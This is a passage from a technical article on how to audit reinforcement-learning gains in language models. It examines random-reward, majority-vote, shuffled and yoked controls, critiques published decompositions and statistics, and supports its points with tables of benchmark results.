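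The test problems were new, which rules out recall of memorized answers. But the model had seen this type of problem in mid-training, a later phase with better and more task-focused text, which included the GSM8K training set and similar material. The experiment therefore does not rule out practice at the skill, which the researchers regard as part of what they want to measure.

They describe three stages. Early checkpoints are "dormant" and improve little under any reward. Later in pre-training, the model becomes "receptive", and true rewards produce large gains but random ones don't. In mid-training, it becomes "autodidactic", and random rewards can produce large gains too. For example, at a checkpoint 5 billion tokens into mid-training, the model scored 13.5%, and random rewards raised that by 26.8 points on average. The gain came mostly from four of the eight runs, which ended between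 59% and 77.5%.

Of the twelve mid-training checkpoints, that one had the largest average gain. At four of the twelve, random rewards lowered the average score, by as much as 11.8 points. Averaging the paper's results over all twelve gives a gain of only about 4 points. Large gains from random rewards are therefore possible at a late checkpoint, but not typical.

The researchers report a similar pattern on other tasks, mostly by plotting the best run at each checkpoint. Their lookup task asks where an invented person lives, given a list of facts. On this task the best run and the average run often moved in opposite directions:

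| Task | Tokens into mid-training | Start (%) | Average run after random rewards (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5 billion | 13.5 | 40.3 | 77.5 |
| Arithmetic | 13 billion | 19.0 | 7.3 | 20.0 |
| Arithmetic | 50 billion | 20.5 | 13.8 | 23.5 |
| Lookup | 5 billion | 55.0 | 18.2 | 81.0 |
| Lookup | 13 billion | 66.0 | 39.8 | 79.5 |
| Lookup | 50 billion | 46.5 | 39.4 | 81.0 |

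Random rewards lowered the average lookup score at every mid-training checkpoint tested, including the 26-billion-token checkpoint, which the table omits. Anyone who saw only the best runs would conclude that random rewards taught the model to do lookup.

The stages also occur at different times for different tasks. After 462 billion tokens of pre-training, true rewards raised lookup from 3.0% to about 97%, while the best arithmetic run reached only 8.5%. A model can be ready to learn one task but not another, so a label such as "receptive" applies to a model on a given task.

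There is better evidence that a model's current accuracy doesn't determine how it will respond to training. The checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After training with true rewards, four runs from the earlier checkpoint ended between 3.5% and 8.5%, and four runs from the later one ended between 16.5% and 55.0%.

### Identical answers, identical coin tosses

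Mao and colleagues ran the experiment that bears most directly on the starting model. They took one checkpoint from the end of pre-training and another from the start of mid-training, and trained both on the same two sets of stored answers, one written by each checkpoint, with the same coin tosses. The later checkpoint gained more on average. Clipping can't explain the difference, because the training didn't use it.

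The researchers planned six statistical tests before these runs, and only one was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. That test compared how far scores moved in either direction on the pre-training checkpoint's answers, where the mid-training checkpoint moved by 13.6 points on average and the pre-training checkpoint by 1.8. The tests for improvement were not significant. On the mid-training checkpoint's answers, however, the mid-training checkpoint's average gain was 10.7 points larger than the pre-training checkpoint's, and a separate interval for this difference (3.3 to 19.0 points) excludes zero.

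The scores themselves depend heavily on a detail of the answer extraction. Some checkpoints answer the question and then invent another one, and the extractor can pick up a number from the invented question. The researchers had planned an alternative rule that stops reading when a new question begins. It changes the results considerably:

| Model trained | Start, original rule (%) | Start, alternative rule (%) | Average after training, alternative rule (%) |
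|---|---|---|---|
| Last pre-training checkpoint | 2.5 | 41.5 | 28.8 or 21.2 |
| First mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | 14.5 | 38.4 or 39.3 |

(The first figure in each pair is for training on the pre-training checkpoint's answers, and the second for training on the mid-training checkpoint's.)

Under the alternative rule, the pre-training checkpoint started out much better than the other checkpoint, and random rewards made it worse. It had looked unresponsive under the original rule because its gains were tiny. The "receptive" stage's 79.5-point gain from true rewards also looks less impressive. It started from the same 2.5%, so if the trained model scores about the same under both rules, roughly half of the gain came from ending the answer in the right place.

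Under the alternative rule, the mid-training checkpoint's average gain rises to about 24 points on either set of answers, which strengthens the case for random rewards. In each set, eight of the 16 runs gained more than ten points and none lost more than ten. This is some of the best evidence that updates without information about correctness can help on unseen problems. But the model may not have learned a new skill, since training only brought it to about the level of the untrained pre-training checkpoint. The start of mid-training may have disrupted behaviour that random updates then partly restored. The researchers caution that they haven't validated the rule as a scoring method.

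Answer format also affects the scores. The prompt asked for the final answer on a line beginning with "####". In the main series of runs, 15 random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints ended at 50% or more under the original grading rule, which accepts other formats. When the researchers counted only answers in the requested format, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. Many of the answers were correct, but the models had stopped using that format.

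### Training on nonsense

If random rewards help a model use ability it already has, the questions used in training may not matter much. Mao and colleagues tested this on the last mid-training checkpoint by changing the training prompts while keeping the arithmetic test the same. Four of the five conditions kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and write the answer in the requested form. The fifth replaced the whole prompt with random tokens. The untrained model scored 20.5%.

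| Training prompt | Runs | Average (%) | Best (%) | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and real problem | 32 | 14.0 | 78.0 | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and shuffled problem | 16 | 15.6 | 55.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated question | 16 | 23.3 | 86.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5 | 68.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

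The paper mainly compares the best score with the instruction (68.5%) to the best score without it (23%). But the average score was lower with the instruction (17.5%) than without it (20.4%). The four large gains with the instruction and none without it are also weak evidence that the instruction makes improvement more likely (p = 0.125).

The instruction clearly made the score less stable. Scores moved up or down by an average of 12.6 points with it and 1.1 points without it, and the movement was larger with the instruction for all 32 seeds. Training on random text alone still changed the model's parameters, and by the researchers' measure the learned corrections were slightly larger than with the instruction. Scores probably moved more with the instruction because updates made in response to a maths instruction change how the model responds to maths instructions, for better or worse. The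 comparison is imperfect because the random text without the instruction also excluded digits and words such as "answer" and "solve".

Two other model families behaved similarly in eight runs per condition. With the instruction and random tokens, Qwen2.5-7B started at about 44% and ended between 0% and 91.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 43% and 51%. One Llama-3.1-8B run rose from 25.5% to 64% with the instruction, but the average fell by 8.9 points.

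Mao and colleagues also cite Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), who used real prompts. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematics questions. When the prompts came from a broad collection of user conversations, the model's MATH score hardly changed and its AMC score fell. Both studies suggest that a random-reward control should use the same prompts as the run it checks.

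### Does reachability explain the gains?

Mao and colleagues call the property behind these results reachability. They define it as the highest expected score a model can attain from its current state, using a permitted set of training methods and a fixed amount of training. For random rewards, they permit only methods that never use the correct answers. The average gain from repeated random-reward runs is then a lower bound on how much the model could improve without the correct answers.

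The definition refers to an expected score, so the right estimate is the average over runs, not the best run. For the checkpoint trained on random tokens with the maths instruction, the estimated gain is therefore −3 points, not the +48 of the best run. A negative result is weak evidence about reachability, because another permitted method might have done better.

Choosing the run with the best test score also reintroduces information about the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing among eight runs this way adds at most three bits. They point out that this doesn't limit the size of the gain, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one.

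The data suggest that models with the same accuracy can respond very differently to training, and that models can respond differently to identical training material. Leaked answers can't explain these differences on freshly generated problems. The data don't show that random rewards reliably reveal hidden ability, because the average gain is often negative and changes sign between neighbouring checkpoints.

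Reachability is also close to circular as an explanation. A model is said to improve under random rewards because it has high random-reward reachability, but the researchers measure reachability by checking whether the model improves under random rewards. To explain the result, reachability would have to predict it from something measured before training. Pass@k could do this because it can be measured on the untrained model, and Mao and colleagues propose studying how random-reward training affects it. They leave the mechanism open and accept that training may only teach the model to produce correct answers more consistently.

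### Choosing models, problems and seeds

An auditor should run the random-reward control on other model families as well as on the model for which a paper claims its gain. The other families can show whether the paper's reward helps where random updates don't. Wu, Wang and colleagues reported that true rewards raised Llama's MATH-500 score by 6.1 points while random rewards lowered it by 5.7, so the correct signal clearly mattered there, even though the gain was small.

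The problems should be newer than the training data of the model under test. AIME 2025 met this condition for Qwen2.5 but doesn't for a model released in 2026. Generated problems are always new, but the starting model may be unable to solve problems of that kind at all. If so, a flat result with random rewards is not evidence for or against leaks. The auditor can check for this by measuring pass@k before training and including a true-reward run as a positive control.

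Reporting the best of several seeds instead of their average can badly mislead readers. In the experiment with random tokens and a maths instruction, 4 of 32 runs gained more than ten points. At that rate, the best of eight seeds would show such a gain 66% of the time, even though the average run lost three points.

An audit can need many seeds. In the same experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the final scores had a standard deviation of about 30 points. With that much spread, an eight-run average has a standard error of more than 10 points, and reducing it to 3 would take about 100 runs. These runs were unusually noisy because each update used only four answers to one problem, whereas Shao and colleagues collected 1,024 answers at each step. Larger batches should need fewer seeds, but an auditor has to measure the spread in the audited setup to find out how many.

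## Splitting a gain into parts with four reward conditions

A random-reward run can't show whether the training needed an answer key, because a model's own answers contain some information about which answer is correct. If 40 of 64 attempts at a question end in the same number, that number is often right. A majority-vote reward uses this agreement in place of the key. Gao places this reward between the random and true rewards to measure how much the key adds.

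### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this reward. It calls the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses, using this label as the answer key. Whenever the model returns to a question, the program picks the label again from new responses, so the labels can change as the model learns.

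The table shows some of the scores before and after training, in percent. Each model trained on each benchmark separately.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

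When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the correct answers instead, its score followed nearly the same curve, so the correct answers seem to have added little in that case.

However, some of the starting scores look too low. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B starts at 32.7% here, at least 19 points below its scores on MATH problems in the evaluations by Hochlehnert and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, a strangely small difference. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and training cut the average response to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624. Much of the 40-point gain may therefore come from finishing answers and stating them clearly. Training on majority-vote labels can teach this without an answer key, since an unfinished response has no answer to match the label.

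### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Majority-vote training makes a model's most common answer more common still. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that, for a single question, the probability of that answer converges to 1 whether or not it is correct. If questions didn't affect one another, the final score would equal the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Gao calls this share prior strength. Sharpening alone would then change the score by

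change = prior strength − pass@1

Suppose a benchmark has ten questions. On four of them the model is right 60% of the time. On the other six it is right 10% of the time and usually gives one particular wrong answer. The model's pass@1 is 30% and its prior strength is 40%, so complete sharpening adds 10 points even though the vote is wrong on most questions. If the model were right 40% of the time on every question and gave the same wrong answer 50% of the time, complete sharpening would lower its pass@1 from 40% to zero.

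The vote therefore only has to be right more often than a single answer is, even if it is wrong on most questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) states much the same condition and adds that it has to hold at every round of training. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was right on 37% of questions at the start, and the model's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, close to what sharpening alone would produce. On MATH-500, the score ended well above the starting model's majority-vote accuracy of 66.4%, so something else helped too, such as better formatting or learning that carried over between questions.

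Zuo and colleagues also point to what they call lucky hits, where a wrong label still gives the correct reward of 0 to every wrong answer that differs from it. As a result, 92% of the rewards on AIME were right at the start, although only 37% of the labels were. The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose 10 of 64 answers share a wrong number, which becomes the label, while 4 are right and the other 50 are scattered errors. The reward is correct for 50 of the 64, or 78%. Each of the ten answers that match the wrong label gets an advantage of +2.32, while the four right ones get −0.43, the same as the scattered errors.

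A wrong majority answer can also reinforce itself, because it earns the reward and so takes a larger share of the next vote, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) prints two responses that Qwen2.5-3B wrote after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. One correctly works out that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams, and the other correctly derives the top speed of a wheel, but both give 0 as the final answer. All the other responses also gave 0, so both earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same behavior in mathematics, where the accuracy of the voted labels rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

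Averages can hide milder damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained this way. On AIME 2025 and MATH-500 together, the models learned to solve 0.7% of the problems from scratch and became less accurate on 21.6% that they could already solve. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the figures were 0.2% and 53.8%, yet its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. For Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the benchmark reliably, they were 0.4% and 0.8%. Individual problems also change status in a frozen model, so attributing all the losses to training would require a matching frozen control.

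The majority-vote score therefore depends on when training stops, so an auditor should fix the number of training steps in advance and use it in every condition.

### The decomposition

Gao's audit compares four accuracies and writes the total gain as a sum of three differences:

true − frozen = (random − frozen) + (majority-vote − random) + (true − majority-vote)

Gao calls the three parts null, elicitation and reward design. The null is the effect of updating the model on noise. Elicitation is the gain from rewarding the model for agreeing with itself, and reward design is the further gain from using the answer key.

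In the formula, the difference between true and random rewards includes both elicitation and reward design, though many researchers treat it as the effect of the reward. A team that credits the whole difference to its answer checker may be claiming a gain that majority voting would have produced without the checker.

Most of Gao's evidence comes from a simulator with no language model. It represents each problem by one number, the prior strength, and applies a simplified form of GRPO. The table gives the results in percentage points.

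| Prior strength | Frozen accuracy (%) | Null | Elicitation | Reward design | True minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16.9 | −0.3 | −7.6 | +26.9 | +19.3 |
| 0.35 | 30.0 | −0.2 | −5.3 | +34.8 | +29.5 |
| 0.50 | 44.4 | 0.0 | +7.9 | +20.7 | +28.7 |
| 0.65 | 59.6 | −0.2 | +17.1 | +4.8 | +21.8 |
| 0.80 | 76.2 | −0.2 | +11.6 | +0.7 | +12.2 |

At a prior strength of 0.80, the frozen model scores 76.2%. Training with random rewards leaves it at 76.0%, majority-vote rewards raise it to 87.6%, and true rewards raise it to 88.3%. True rewards therefore beat random rewards by about 12 points, but less than one of those points comes from using the answer key instead of the majority vote.

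At 0.20, the frozen model scores 16.9% and random rewards leave it at 16.6%. Majority-vote rewards lower the score to 9.0%, because the popular answers are mostly wrong, and true rewards raise it to 35.9%. Reward design accounts for 26.9 points, or 139% of the 19.3-point difference between true and random rewards. The share exceeds 100% because elicitation is negative.

The rows for 0.20 and 0.65 best support Gao's argument. The difference between true and random rewards is about 20 points in both, but the answer key adds 26.9 points beyond majority voting in one and 4.8 in the other, so you can't distinguish the two cases from that difference alone.

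Gao goes further and calls true minus random a biased estimate, but whether it is biased depends on the question. True minus random is the right measure of what a correct signal adds to a signal without information. True minus majority-vote shows whether an answer key is worth having when the alternative is majority voting, which needs no key. At a prior strength of 0.20, 7.6 of the 26.9 points credited to reward design only make up for damage that majority voting did. For a team that never considered majority voting, the key is worth the remaining 19.3 points.

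The formula also holds for any four numbers, because the middle terms cancel. It would hold even if someone had mislabelled the conditions or miscopied the scores. An exact sum therefore doesn't show that the parts are named correctly, and each name needs its own evidence.

### The crossover

According to Gao, majority-vote rewards help when prior strength is above 0.5 and hurt when it is below. In the simulator, however, elicitation is already +7.9 points at 0.50, and linear interpolation between the values at 0.35 and 0.50 crosses zero at about 0.41.

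The definition of prior strength is a bigger problem. If it is the share of questions whose most common answer is right, complete sharpening should bring the score to about 80% in the last row and 20% in the first, a small gain in both. The simulated scores went to 87.6% and 9.0% instead. Those results make more sense if prior strength is roughly the chance that a single answer to any question is right. With an 80% chance, nearly every majority vote is right and the score rises towards 100%, while with a 20% chance most are wrong and it falls towards zero.

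Gao's instructions for users suggest estimating prior strength by pass@1, which treats pass@1 and majority-vote accuracy as interchangeable. The two can differ widely on real benchmarks. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a pass@1 of 12.9% and a majority-vote accuracy of 37%. Both are below 0.5, so Gao's rule predicts that majority-vote training would do harm, but the score tripled. Random updates may have caused some of that rise, but the rise is hard to reconcile with a harmful vote. An auditor would do better to measure both quantities and look at the gap.

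### The factorial experiment

To treat the reward-design part as a fixed property of a reward, one would have to assume that it doesn't depend on the model. Gao tested this in the simulator with a factorial experiment, which tries every combination of several factors. There were three factors with two settings each:

- the reward, true or majority-vote
- prior strength, 0.80 or 0.35
- filtering, which discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, on or off

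The estimated effects were +0.091 for the true reward, +0.231 for high prior strength and zero for filtering. The interaction between reward and prior strength, which measures how much the effect of one depends on the other, was −0.089.

These estimates fit the simulator's other results only if they are regression coefficients with the two settings coded as −1 and +1. Then the advantage of the true reward over majority voting is 2 × (0.091 − 0.089), or 0.4 points, at high prior strength and 2 × (0.091 + 0.089), or 36 points, at low prior strength. The sweep over prior strengths gave 0.7 and 34.8 points. So the advantage of the true reward almost disappears when the model's votes are good, and a figure measured on one model can't be applied to another.

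Gao summarises the interaction with a ratio of 0.385, described as the interaction divided by the effect of the reward. That ratio would be 0.089 / 0.091, or 0.98. The published figure is 0.089 / 0.231, the interaction divided by the effect of prior strength. Gao also compares the ratio with a limit of 0.03 that was meant for the interaction itself. Neither error changes the conclusion, because the interaction of 0.089 also exceeds the limit and the corrected ratio makes the dependence look stronger.

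The filtering result is less informative than it seems. Gao presents it as evidence that filtering does not explain the gains from spurious rewards, but in GRPO, a group whose answers all earn the same reward already has zero advantages, so removing it should hardly matter in a simple simulator.

Repeated measurements in the simulator also differ by more than their error bars. A pilot at a prior strength of 0.80 measured elicitation at 9.3 points (95% interval 8.8 to 9.7), while the sweep measured 11.6. A pilot at 0.25 gave +0.6 points, although the sweep gave −7.6 at 0.20 and −5.3 at 0.35. Gao reads the pilot result as a sign that 0.25 is near the crossover, which contradicts the sweep. The experiments may have used different settings, such as the length of training. If so, the size and even the sign of the parts depend on those settings as well as on prior strength.

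### A check without training

Gao next looked for the same parts in a real model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, without training it, using 24 GSM8K problems and six sampled answers to each. A single answer stood in for both the frozen and random conditions, and the most common of the six stood in for majority-vote training. For true-reward training, Gao used the answer key to pick a correct answer if any of the six was correct.

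The accuracies were 35.4%, 45.8% and 70.8%, so the elicitation part is 10.4 points (29% of the difference) and the reward-design part is 25.0 points (71%).

The part of the gain credited to reward design can't be negative, because picking with the key succeeds whenever any of the six answers is right and so never does worse than the vote. The 70.8% is the model's pass@6, which benefits from extra attempts and may not be close to a trained model's score on one attempt. The sample is also so small that 10.4 points is only two and a half problems. Voting helped here even though it was right on fewer than half the problems, which again goes against a crossover at 0.5.

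### The small GRPO runs

Gao trained two models with GRPO on GSM8K under all four conditions. Each run used LoRA, lasted 80 steps with six answers per question, and included a penalty for drifting from the frozen model. Gao describes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as having a strong prior and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a weaker one. The table gives the number of the 50 evaluation problems each model solved.

| Model | Frozen | Random | Majority-vote | True |
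|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 22 | 22 | 24 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25 | 24 | 23 | 26 |

For Qwen the parts are 0, +4 and +10 points, and for Llama they are −2, −2 and +6. The simulator predicted that random rewards would do nothing, that elicitation would change sign between a strong and a weak prior, and that the reward-design share would vary between models. Gao concludes that all of these predictions came true, with a reward-design share of 71% for Qwen and 150% for Llama.

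The differences are too small to support this on a test of 50 problems. Each problem is worth 2 points, so the change of sign comes from two extra problems for Qwen and one fewer for Llama. The standard error of a score near one half is √(0.25/50), or about 7 points. Comparing two runs on the same problems removes some of that error, but not enough. If they disagree on ten of the 50 problems, their difference still has a standard error of about 6 points. Even Qwen's total gain of seven problems is uncertain. If Qwen solved ten new problems after training but failed three it had solved before, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

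The shares are even more fragile. Llama's 150% is three problems divided by two, so it would have been 300% if the random-reward run had solved one more problem.

Gao acknowledges errors of a few points and asks readers to rely on the sign of each part rather than its size. With differences of one or two problems, the sign is uncertain too. If both elicitation parts were noise, the predicted pair of signs would still appear about a quarter of the time.

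The labels "strong" and "weak" don't match the results either. Llama started at 50% and Qwen at 44%, so Llama had the stronger prior by the pass@1 estimate that Gao recommends. If those scores are accurate, the runs contradict the predicted pattern. But the same Llama model scored 35% in the check without training, which shows how much an estimate from a few dozen problems can vary with the sample and settings.

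A convincing test would need several hundred problems, several training seeds per condition, and majority-vote accuracy measured before training. Gao's paper is a single-author preprint with public code. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent replication.

### When the null isn't zero

Gao's simulator gives a null near zero, but it represents each problem by one number, so it can't capture other things that random rewards can change in a real model, such as its use of Python, its answer format or the length of its responses. The small GRPO runs were also unlikely to show a large effect, because they were short and the penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

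For the larger and longer runs by Shao and colleagues, which had no such penalty, Gao's formula gives a null of 21.4 points, elicitation of 5.7 and reward design of 2.0. The small reward-design part agrees with the simulator's result for a strong prior. But the null, which Gao expects to be empty, makes up almost three quarters of the total gain. Gao also describes true minus random as large in this case, but it is only 7.7 points.

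A large null also makes the other parts harder to interpret. Random and true rewards changed the model's use of Python in different ways, so the 5.7 and 2.0 points are only differences between final scores and don't isolate separate processes within one run.

Errors in neighbouring parts are also linked. If the random-reward run scores 3 points too high by chance, the null part is 3 points too high and the elicitation part is 3 points too low, while the total stays the same. If final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points and the auditor runs eight seeds per condition, each part has a standard error of 5 × √(2/8), or 2.5 points, which is larger than the reward-design part in this example. Random-reward runs can vary much more than this example assumes, as Mao and colleagues found with OLMo-2.

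### What majority votes know about correctness

When the most common answer is right, the majority-vote reward is identical to the true reward for every answer in the group. The difference between majority-vote and random rewards therefore includes the effect of a partly correct signal. Unlike random rewards, this signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, although it comes from the model's own answers. The name "elicitation" leaves out this effect, because it suggests that majority-vote training only brings out what the model already prefers.

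*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* presents the strongest evidence that this matters. The researchers calculated, for the same sets of answers, the direction in which each reward would push the model's parameters. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Even two batches with true rewards agree only partly, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84, because each batch contains different questions. Majority-vote updates agreed with true-reward updates about as well as true-reward updates agreed with each other. After correction for the noise from sampling questions, the cosine was between 1.00 and 1.01 for all five models. (The true value can't exceed 1, but an estimate can.)

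This happens even though many votes are wrong, because the errors mostly cancel. Suppose, as a simplification, that 70 questions with correct labels each push the model one unit in a shared direction, and 30 with wrong labels each push it one unit in unrelated directions. The correct pushes add up to 70 units, while the wrong ones typically add up to √30, or about 5.5. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions. A first-order estimate found that the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

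The effect of reward errors depends on whether they have something in common. When the researchers reversed about 20% of the true rewards at random, the corrected cosine stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same proportion according to a shared rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. They predict, but have not shown, that majority voting will fail for the same reason on questions about widespread misconceptions, where a model's errors follow a pattern. This prediction matters for papers on honesty because a model that has learned a popular false belief will vote for it repeatedly.

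Learning can also transfer from one question to another. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Making the most common answer to each question more frequent can't turn a wrong majority into a correct one. A large elicitation part may therefore include something closer to learning than the name implies.

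Having an answer key still helped in these runs, and how much depends on the accuracy measure. Over the 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 with true rewards. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose by 2.6 and 9.9 points, respectively. Gao's reward-design part would therefore be 2.5 points on the first measure and 7.3 on the second, for the same pair of trained models. The runs were short and involved one model from the Qwen family, so the figures may differ in other settings. *TRUER* (2026) gives further reason to think that wrong votes cause part of the gap. Its method uses a limited set of labelled problems to learn to correct unreliable votes, which brought majority-vote training closer to the result with true rewards.

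The result of a majority-vote condition also depends on which model votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* compares labels from the current model with labels from the frozen starting model after 20 steps. The two sets were about equally accurate (35% and 33% of votes correct), but the current labels produced 98% of the true-reward update and the frozen ones only 63%. An auditor who reports a majority-vote condition therefore has to specify whether the labels were fixed, as in the runs by Shao and colleagues, or changed with the model. Comparison with fixed labels could make the answer key look more valuable than comparison with updated ones.

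## Controls that match everything except the informative signal

A coin-toss reward carries no information about correctness, but it also differs from a true reward in other ways. It rewards about half of the answers to every question throughout training, whereas a true reward might go to 5% of the answers to a hard question and 90% of those to an easy one, and both shares tend to rise as the model improves. A true reward may also favour a particular format or length. Any of these differences could help a true-reward run beat a random-reward run, so auditors need other controls to rule them out.

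The reward rate alone changes how much the model trains. With 16 answers per question and a 5% chance that each is right, 44% of groups contain no right answer, so all their advantages are zero. If a fair coin sets the rewards instead, all 16 are equal only about once in 33,000 groups. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) finds by several measures that the signal from right-or-wrong rewards is strongest when about half the answers pass. One measure counts pairs of one passing and one failing answer. A group of 16 has 64 such pairs if eight answers pass but 15 if one does. On a hard benchmark, coin-flip rewards may therefore produce stronger updates than the reward under audit does.

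### Shuffled rewards

An auditor can match the reward rate by running the real checker and then shuffling its rewards among the answers to each question. Suppose the answers to the cookie question are 6, 8, 12 and 6, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. A shuffle might produce 0, 1, 0 and 1, which rewards the 8 and one of the 6s. The question still gets two rewards, but they go to randomly chosen answers. This control tests whether the gain depends on rewarding right answers or only on giving each question as many rewards as the checker did.

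Shuffling the rewards among a model's answers to the same question leaves a little information in them. It breaks the link between rewards and individual answers but, unlike a coin toss, keeps the link between rewards and questions. If the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, their rewards are equal, so shuffling changes nothing and the question produces no update. The shuffled run therefore concentrates on questions of middling difficulty, and identifying those requires the answer key. Shuffling across the whole batch removes this information, but the number of positive rewards per question then no longer matches the real run.

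A shuffled control can have a nonzero effect. *ReplayLens* (2026), which studies how AI agents use the outcomes of past actions, shuffled training labels within each of 192 blocks, so each block kept its own set of labels. A component fitted to the real labels had a small benefit, but in five fits to shuffled labels, the sign of the effect reversed. The researchers treat these fits as a measure of variation between shuffles, not as independent experiments, which is right because all five reuse the same data.

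### Yoked rewards

Shuffling doesn't reproduce the rise in the reward rate during a successful run, because the number of rewards depends on the control model's own accuracy, which may stay low. A yoked control replays the original run's rewards, in order, to a second copy of the model, whatever that copy answers. The name comes from animal experiments. In one from 1967, a dog could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, while its yoked partner received shocks of the same number and duration but could not end them.

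Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied this design to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and measured how fast it later learned a new task rather than its benchmark score. In the first phase, copies of the model played a game in which they chose A or B twice. The contingent copy earned a reward with probability 0.9 for choosing B and then A, and with probability 0.1 for any other sequence. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its own choices.

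The contingent copies learned the new task faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 points of expected reward. This could be because useful rewards helped the contingent copies or because useless rewards harmed the yoked ones. Schulz therefore added a third arm with no reward signal, whose copies received only the supervised practice on a second game that all the copies shared. Across eight other starting models, contingent copies gained 3.8 points more than the third arm, and yoked copies gained 0.6 points more, with an interval that includes zero. The advantage therefore came mostly from informative rewards.

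An audit needs a frozen control as a third arm for the same reason. If training on random or yoked rewards lowers a model's score, the gap between that score and the score from true rewards includes the damage. Comparing both scores with the frozen model's score separates the damage from the improvement.

Yoking matches the rewards but not the answers the copies practise. The contingent copies produced the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies in 634. To measure the effect of practice, Schulz trained further copies to imitate the contingent copies' answers without the individual rewards. These imitating copies gained 3.4 points more than the third arm, nearly as much as the contingent copies did. Each answer of B on the first turn also carried a small penalty, which gave the yoked copies something to learn.

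A second experiment removed both problems. Schulz wrote the answers in advance, gave the same ones to both copies, and dropped the cost. In every update, two of the eight plays had the target sequence. One copy was rewarded for those two plays and the other for two plays chosen at random, as in a shuffled control. The copy with informative rewards again learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 points.

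These results come from button games and two small models in which only some of the parameters were trained. They also don't show what the random rewards lacked. The informative rewards always pushed the model in the same direction, while the random ones pushed it in directions that largely cancelled out. Schulz asks whether a consistent push would be enough, even if the rewards didn't depend on the answers. Testing that kind of explanation requires a control with a consistent target but no useful content.

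### Training targets without content

Wang (2026) ran several controls of this kind in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks that reward the model only for completing them. Some runs also trained the model to predict what it would observe after its next action, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible.

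In the comparison below, the model learned the predictions through an auxiliary loss, an extra supervised step that trains it to reproduce a target text. The predictions did not affect the reward, so the controls shuffle or replace the target texts and leave the rewards unchanged. Each row is a single run, and all runs use the same random seed.

| Condition | Extra training | Success late in training (%) | Success in final test (%) |
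|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| Compute-matched replay | A second pass over the same data | 48.9 | 48.6 |
| Random tokens | Random words without the prediction format | 61.5 | 67.9 |
| Random vocabulary | The format filled with unrelated words | 73.4 | 87.1 |
| Shuffled targets | True descriptions attached to the wrong steps | 76.0 | 81.4 |
| True targets | True descriptions of the next observation | 69.3 | 68.6 |

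The first column of scores averages the last six evaluations during training, each on 32 games. The final test used 140 games.

The true targets added about 20 points over the baseline late in training and 26 in the final test. Shuffled targets, which described the wrong moments, did at least as well, and so did targets with no words from the environment. With only the baseline for comparison, a researcher might have concluded that the model benefited from learning how its environment works. A second pass over the data left the score close to the baseline, so extra computation wasn't the cause. Random changes of a matched size didn't help either, and that run scored 43.2% late in training. The model seems to have needed a definite text to learn, whether or not the text was true.

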